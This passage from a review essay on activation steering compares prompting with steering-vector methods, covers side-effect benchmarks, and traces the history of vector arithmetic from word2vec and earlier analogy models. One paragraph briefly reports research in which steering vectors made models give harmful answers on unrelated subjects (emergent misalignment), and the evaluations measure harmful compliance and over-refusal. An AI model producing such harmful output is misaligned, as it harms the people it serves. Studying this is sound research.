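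Jørgensen and Hansen also found replies that fully matched a label but got a concept rating of 0 from the judge. In a small trial, students gave higher scores than the judge on some of the ratings, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method. Jørgensen and Hansen consider it natural that prompts work better, since developers train these models to follow instructions. They describe steering with features as an exercise in "controlled damage" that is more useful for research than for products.

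### Vectors trained to imitate a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, used the winning method as a teacher. They let a model answer a question with an added instruction, for example to flatter the user. They then ran the same answer through the model twice, once after the question with the instruction and once after the question alone. The difference between the two activations at token t is what the prompt did there:

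Δ_t = h_t(with instruction) − h_t(without instruction)

If prompting worked like ordinary steering, Δ_t would be the same vector c·v at every token. In fact its length varied greatly. The instruction changed some tokens' activations strongly and hardly touched others. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the activation itself:

h'_t = h_t + c · max(0, w · h_t + b) · v

The direction v is still fixed, but the weights w and the number b determine how much of it each token receives. If w · h_t + b is 3 at one token and −2 at the next, the method adds 3c·v at the first and nothing at the second. The researchers trained v, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. They call the result a prompt steering replacement (PSR). It can act at one layer, or at all layers with separate values for each.

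They tested it on the Persona Vectors data, which measure how strongly a model's replies show a trait. The traits in the final test were evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Stronger steering makes text less coherent, so they adjusted each method's strength until the steered replies were as coherent as the prompted ones. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| Method | Layers | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
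|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means | one | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Fixed vector trained to imitate the prompt | one | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR | one | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Fixed vectors trained to imitate the prompt | all | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR | all | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The all-layer PSR beat the prompt on all three models, by 1.0, 0.7 and 12.3 points, but only the margin on Qwen is large. The variable strength added 9 to 25 points when the method acted at a single layer, but at all layers it changed the score by −3.3, 5.1 and 0.3 points. Most of the gain over ordinary steering came from training the vectors to imitate a prompt and from intervening at every layer. Because it adds trained vectors at every layer, the method also differs from the single averaged direction that steering papers usually present as a concept.

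Language models again judged the replies, and here they also filtered the training data. Heyman and Vandeputte trained their vectors only on replies that the judges had rated as coherent and as showing the trait, then had the same judges score the test replies. Heyman and Vandeputte acknowledge that this filter may let a vector surpass the prompt it imitates. The filter may also have fitted the vectors partly to the judges' scoring tendencies.

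Results were more mixed on IFEval, which does not use such a judge. Instead, a program checks whether each reply obeys instructions about format. For this test, the researchers trained the best PSR models to make successful replies more likely rather than to match activations. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed under each method.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma-2 9B |
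|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither prompt nor steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| PSR, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt and single-layer PSR | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

Used without a prompt, the all-layer PSR beat prompting on only one of the four models, Gemma-2 2B. On Mistral, two other steering methods beat prompting: the single-layer PSR (62.7%) and trained fixed vectors at all layers (69.2%). The all-layer PSR lost on the other models partly because some instructions contain a number, such as a request for three sections, and a vector for "several sections" doesn't specify how many. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out the five types of instruction with such details, the all-layer PSR beat prompting on three models. The last row has the most useful result for practice, that adding a vector to a prompt raised accuracy by 7 to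 24 points, though coherence fell slightly on every model and by 6 points on Mistral.

On the AxBench concepts for layer 20, the all-layer PSR scored 0.871 against the prompt's 0.731 on the smaller Gemma model, and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger. HyperSteer, a 2025 method in which a second network produces a vector from a written description, had also scored slightly higher than the prompt, with 0.742 and 1.091. Prompting beat all the steering methods that Wu and colleagues tested, but it no longer beats all steering on this benchmark. The PSR scored higher than the prompt because it expressed the concept more strongly, though on the smaller model its replies were noticeably less relevant to the question.

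The imitation also provides evidence about representation. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far a method's changes to the activations were from the prompt's, relative to the size of the prompt's own changes:

error = |Δ_prompt − Δ_method| / |Δ_prompt|

No steering gives an error of 1. In the smaller Llama, from layer 10 onwards, the all-layer PSR was closer to the sycophancy prompt than differently worded sycophancy prompts were to one another. One direction per layer, with a variable strength, thus captured much of what the instruction did inside the model. This supports a sycophancy direction more strongly than a change in the output does, because it concerns what the model does in ordinary use. Ordinary single-layer steering had an error above 1 at the layer where it acted, so it imitated the prompt worse there than no steering did, although later layers partly corrected this. For several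 format instructions, training hardly reduced the error, so a single direction per layer was not enough for them.

### Side effects

AxBench would not reveal a vector that makes a model worse at arithmetic or readier to help with a crime. *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, an evaluation from October 2026, covers more of what can go wrong. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including prompts and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models at layer 20. They measured how strongly each method expressed a concept and what it did to eleven other measures. These cover relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, format instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The combined side effect is the average loss, with each measure divided by its range:

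side effect = (1/11) Σ_j (unsteered score_j − steered score_j) / range_j

Scores are reversed on measures where lower is better, so a side effect of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

The all-layer PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 of a possible 2 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. No steering method, at any strength, expressed concepts more strongly than the main prompt baseline without causing greater side effects. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights for each model to check that this result didn't depend on weighting all eleven measures equally. It held for 99.8% of the sets on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger. With weights concentrated on a few measures, it held for 89% and 92%.

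The finding means only that no steering method beats the prompt on both counts. The prompt doesn't beat the PSR on both counts either, because the PSR expresses concepts more strongly. A smaller test on 50 concepts gives exact figures for both. Gains and losses are relative to the unsteered model, on scales from 0 to 2, and the combined score is the harmonic mean from AxBench.

| Model | Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Combined score gained |
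|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.844 |
| 2B | PSR, all layers | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 0.947 |
| 2B | Difference of means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.219 |
| 2B | Scrambled labels | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.004 | −0.006 |
| 9B | Prompt | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 1.028 |
| 9B | PSR, all layers | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 1.180 |
| 9B | Difference of means | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 | 0.346 |
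| 9B | Scrambled labels | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.027 |

The PSR has the higher combined score on both models, but it reduces relevance four to five times as much as the prompt does. That loss might be acceptable to someone who needs a concept in nearly every reply, but not to someone who mainly needs good answers. Difference of means looks worse than the prompt in every column.

For the scrambled-label rows, Yang and colleagues split the training examples at random and computed the difference of means as before. These vectors produced almost none of the concept, while those from the true labels raised its rating by 0.314 and 0.457. Ordinary steering by difference of means therefore does depend on the examples' content, though it performs much worse than a prompt. However, the scrambled vectors also barely reduced relevance or fluency, so they hardly disturbed the model at the chosen strength.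 This makes the control less demanding than it looks. SteerCheck's comparison, which matched the side effects first, was harder to pass.

Prompts also need no examples. When Yang and colleagues reduced the training data from 144 examples per concept to 24, the PSR's gain in combined score fell behind the prompt's, at 0.628 against 0.785 on the smaller model and 0.914 against 1.062 on the larger. Difference of means gained only 0.027 and 0.209. The steering strengths came from the full training data, so a new search for strengths might have helped the steering methods a little.

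Side effects tended to grow when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. On the smaller model, difference-of-means vectors expressed the concept about as strongly in the new languages (0.309 against 0.314), but the loss of relevance more than doubled, from 0.265 to 0.606. With prompting, the loss rose from 0.111 to 0.197. Measuring only how strongly the concept was expressed would have missed these side effects and made the vectors seem to transfer almost perfectly.

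GPT-4o-mini rated concept, relevance and fluency in all these comparisons. Another language model scored two of the nine side effects, those for harmful and refused requests. The other seven were scored against known answers or by fixed rules, so the side-effect results depend less on a judge than the concept ratings do. This matters because judges can fail, as SteerCheck's did when Luo and colleagues compared it with human ratings.

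As a side effect, weak steering with certain vectors slightly raised the smaller model's score on general knowledge, and reversing the vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The effect of a random disturbance would not depend on the vector's sign, so these vectors apparently carry something besides the concept they are named after, which counts against the identity claim. The unintended part can also be dangerous. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found that vectors derived from training on one narrow kind of unsafe material made models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, again according to a language model's ratings.

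## Which predecessors the papers cited

The arithmetic behind *king* − *man* + *woman* was forty years old when word2vec appeared. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* (1973), the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson placed animals in a space where pairs that people judged less similar were farther apart. To complete "a is to a∗ as b is to what?", their model computes the point a∗ − a + b, the fourth corner of a parallelogram, and favours the animals nearest to it.

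The model also predicts how often people will choose each answer. If answer i lies at a distance d_i from the target, its probability is

p_i = e^(−α d_i) / Σ_j e^(−α d_j)

where α sets how sharply preference falls with distance. With α = 1 and four answers at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the probabilities are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. People in the experiments ranked a short list of answers, so the model had to predict the whole order and not just the favourite. The word2vec test checked only the top word, and it needed the exclusion rule to keep b from taking first place.

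Rumelhart and Abrahamson's model is a direct predecessor because it performs the same operation. The source of the vectors was new in 2013. Rumelhart and Abrahamson derived theirs from human judgements of a few dozen animals, while word2vec learned vectors for up to a million words from ordinary text.

Peter Turney's latent relational analysis, from 2005, solves analogies by giving each pair of words a single vector, which records how often various short phrases join the two words in a large collection of text. The pair *mason* and *stone* resembles the pair *carpenter* and *wood* because similar phrases connect the words in each. On multiple-choice analogies from the SAT, an American college entrance test, the method did about as well as the average applicant. It performs the same task as word2vec without subtracting vectors, and it would have made a natural baseline.

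Mikolov and colleagues cited Turney's method in the first word2vec paper but left a comparison with it to future work. Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, notes that the word2vec papers cite relatively few works from before 2000. He names two exceptions, by Jeffrey Elman and Zellig Harris; neither is by Rumelhart and Abrahamson. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace vector analogies to research on word meaning from before word2vec, including Turney's.

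### How the king and queen example spread

Church mainly asks why some papers collect so many citations. He argues that simplicity and easy access count for more than being the earliest or strongest paper on a subject, and that citations often go to papers that are neither. Borrowing from Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, he says a new trend needs promising early results and enough unfinished work for others to contribute. A result that is too convincing may attract fewer people because it leaves them less to improve.

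The king and queen example met both conditions. Anyone could download the code and get *queen*. But only two of the program's ten best answers were both feminine and singular, so there was obviously more to do.

Church writes that the program tries all the words in the vocabulary and picks the one nearest to the sum, without mentioning that it excludes *king*, *man* and *woman*. Linzen had criticized that exclusion earlier the same year, but Church cites him only for two other points, that the Google set had become the standard test and that multiplying similarities works slightly better than adding them.

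Church found a different flaw in the Google set. Every word in it appears in at least two of the four positions of a question, so the right answers all come from a list of 905 words, and a program can ignore the roughly 299,000 other words in the vocabulary. The word b alone determines the answer 85% of the time and narrows it to at most two words 99.6% of the time. If b is *Argentina*, for instance, the answer is either *Argentinean* or *peso*. Church used these regularities to reach 98.7% accuracy, compared with 65.6% in the first word2vec paper.

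He admits that gaming the test is pointless in itself, but concludes that researchers should not rely on this set alone. The same word2vec vectors did much worse on real SAT questions he had adapted to the same format.

Activation addition had a similar appeal. Its example of changing hatred to love was memorable, the code was public, and Turner and colleagues report that they found most of their example prompts in minutes. By Church's reasoning, we would expect such a method to attract users before anyone had compared it thoroughly with the alternatives. We don't know how much of its popularity came from the examples.

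### The reference lists of two steering papers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, presented a similar method in June 2023, a month after the forum post on activation addition. They wanted LLaMA to answer more truthfully. For each attention head, they trained a linear probe to distinguish true answers from false ones, then kept the heads whose probes did best. While the model writes, they change the activation x of each chosen head at every new token:

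x' = x + α σ θ

Here θ is a direction associated with true answers, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α sets the strength. Because of σ, the shift is larger for heads whose activations vary more along θ.

The table compares their reference list with that of the activation addition paper, in the version that claims state-of-the-art results.

| Earlier work | Turner and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
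|---|---|---|
| word2vec analogies | cited | not cited |
| Arithmetic on image codes | cited (Larsen; White) | not cited |
| Radford and colleagues' sentiment unit | not cited | cited only as a source of text data |
| Shen and colleagues' sentence vectors | not cited | not cited |
| Plug and Play Language Models | cited | cited |
| Subramani and colleagues | cited | cited |
| Task arithmetic | cited | cited |
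| Linzen; Rogers and colleagues; Schluter | not cited | not cited |

Both groups cite the most similar earlier work on transformers and say what it contributed. Turner and colleagues credit Subramani and colleagues with the term "steering vector" in the first lines of their abstract. Li and colleagues trace the idea of changing activations back to Plug and Play Language Models. They also cite the forum post on activation addition, which reached their university group within weeks.

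The most notable omission is Shen and colleagues' tense vector, which they presented as a sentence-level version of the king and queen example. Turner and colleagues' account of earlier work goes straight from word vectors to language models, and Shen and colleagues' autoencoder belongs between the two. But the autoencoder is a different kind of model, and someone searching for work on GPT-2 could easily have missed it.

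The missing critics matter more in Turner and colleagues' paper, which uses word analogies as classic evidence that vector arithmetic captures part of meaning. Readers would need the criticism to judge that evidence. Li and colleagues don't appeal to word analogies, so they had little reason to discuss how researchers score them.

A missing reference doesn't prove that researchers were unaware of the work, let alone that they meant to hide it. Turner and colleagues clearly knew of Merullo and colleagues' vector arithmetic in GPT-2, which they discussed in their forum post as parallel research, but their paper doesn't cite it. Page limits or a change of focus could explain such an omission.

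A reference also doesn't prove that researchers used the work it names. Li and colleagues cite the paper on the sentiment unit, one of the earliest examples of steering a text model, but as the source for Open Web Text, a collection of web pages. They probably confused it with the 2019 paper on GPT-2, which has the same first author and describes the data that Open Web Text imitates. Church cites Linzen without mentioning the exclusion rule, and Park and colleagues cite Fournier and colleagues without mentioning the shuffled-pair control. Someone who only counted references would record all three as proper acknowledgements.

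Two papers are also too small a sample for the table to show how common any of the gaps are. The reference lists of the papers on contrastive activation addition and representation engineering (a broader set of methods from late 2023) remain unchecked on these points, as do those of the 2026 steering papers and most of Park and colleagues' list.

### Cited methods as baselines

Li and colleagues tested their method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to provoke common misconceptions. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always declining to comment.

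| Method, using 5% of the questions as examples | Score |
|---|---|
| Original LLaMA | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1% |
| Inference-time intervention | 43.5% |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5% |
| Examples in the prompt and intervention | 51.4% |

Prompting with examples worked better than the intervention, and adding the intervention to the prompt raised the score by another 1.9 points. Heyman and Vandeputte later found a larger gain from combining a vector with a prompt.

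Li and colleagues also compared several directions, tuning the strength of each one separately. In this test, which used more of the questions as examples, a random direction scored 31.2%, the probe's weights 34.8%, and the difference between the average activations for true and false answers 42.3%. The random direction's score shows that pushing the activations in an arbitrary direction is not enough. As in AxBench, the probe's weights were much less effective for steering than the difference of means.

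The most effective direction therefore had the longest history, from the image models of 2015 to the work of Subramani and colleagues. Li and colleagues relate it to whitening and colouring, a way of matching activation statistics that is common in image networks, rather than to this earlier work. They cite Subramani and colleagues elsewhere, as work on changing a text's style.

Their baselines are good but include none of the earlier steering methods they cite. They point out that Plug and Play Language Models needs repeated forward and backward passes, which gives their method a practical advantage but doesn't show which one works better. Turner and colleagues left the same kind of gap. They distinguish their work from representation engineering by noting that they steer different models on different tasks, and those differences are why readers can't compare the results.

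At least one later paper, *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), includes these predecessors alongside the newest method. Its account of activation engineering starts with Plug and Play Language Models, then covers steering vectors from frozen models, and then activation addition. It presents activation addition as a way to avoid extra optimization and labelled data, which is the narrow claim that Turner and colleagues could defend. The account leaves out the earlier work on image codes and word vectors.

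### Two research communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute much of the lost history to a division between two groups of researchers who study the inside of language models. One group grew out of natural language processing, had published such studies since at least 2016, and started its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. The other calls its work mechanistic interpretability, a term Chris Olah introduced around 2020 for research on image models. He wanted to distinguish this research from the dominant method of the time, which highlights the pixels that most affect a model's answer.

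In 2021 Olah's group turned to language models, where others were already pursuing similar goals. Many newcomers joined from outside the field because they feared advanced AI could endanger humanity. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and some argued against publishing at all, for fear of speeding up dangerous progress. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that many language researchers didn't know this community existed, while popular guides for newcomers began their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022. A reader who relied on one would have missed word2vec, its critics, the sentiment unit and Plug and Play Language Models.

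When the newer group began to publish at academic conferences, language researchers complained that it was reinventing known methods. One complaint concerned steering. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) set out to "identify and characterize the emerging area" of that name and said that it drew on cognitive neuroscience. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, then wrote a public post to Andy Zou and co-author Dan Hendrycks about their work on using models' representations to interpret and control them. He called the work important but said that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he pointed to direct precedents and better baselines.

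They also document a case in which a newer paper received credit for an older idea. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run, to see how that activation affects the output. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer group, attributed the technique to a 2022 paper on editing facts. Two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

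The newer community also repeated older debates about evidence. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that language researchers criticized early probes for lacking proper baselines, after some probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. They argue that recent probes and sparse autoencoders have many of the same problems, above all the lack of evidence that the model uses what the method finds. More recent work on steering includes control tasks, scrambled labels and random directions, which address the same kind of objection.

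In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) summarize the reply from defenders of mechanistic interpretability, who claim that detailed accounts of a model's mechanisms give deeper insight into its behaviour than older methods did. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept part of this. They consider the approach new and important for image models, and agree that work on pairs of cooperating attention heads went beyond earlier studies of single heads. They also credit the newer community with most of the field's growth and popularity. But they see its methods for language models as a direct continuation of existing research.

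Their history is well documented but not neutral, since both authors list their own papers among the older community's work. The evidence for the accusation of rediscovery is mostly short social media posts, which don't measure how often each community cites the other.

The division also explains only some of the gaps found here. Turner and colleagues belonged to the newer community and first published on its forum, yet they cited Subramani and colleagues and Plug and Play Language Models. The analogy critics were easy to overlook from either side. Ethayarajh and colleagues came from natural language processing and wrote about word analogies, but they cited none of the three main critiques of the analogy test. Even Saphra and Wiegreffe, whose subject is forgotten research, leave out the exclusion rule when they summarize the criticism of word vectors, though they mention the influence of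 word frequency and the weak link between a vector's properties and a model's behaviour.

Recent surveys contain some signs that the communities are moving closer. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that the clash led to a productive dialogue in which both sides reconsidered and combined their methods, but they give no example. They also cite Saphra and Wiegreffe as saying that both communities shared the goal of AI safety, which Saphra and Wiegreffe associate mainly with the newer community.

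*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it cites predecessors itself. Saphra co-wrote it with researchers from the newer community. It traces sparse autoencoders to research on sparse coding from the 1990s, and compares the search for circuits in language models with attempts in the same decade to extract simple machines from recurrent networks. Its overview colour-codes representative citations by whether the work was formally published, which helps readers see how much of the field rests on blog posts and preprints. Its opening history runs from the neural networks of the 1960s to probes, transformers and sparse autoencoders, but omits word-vector analogies.
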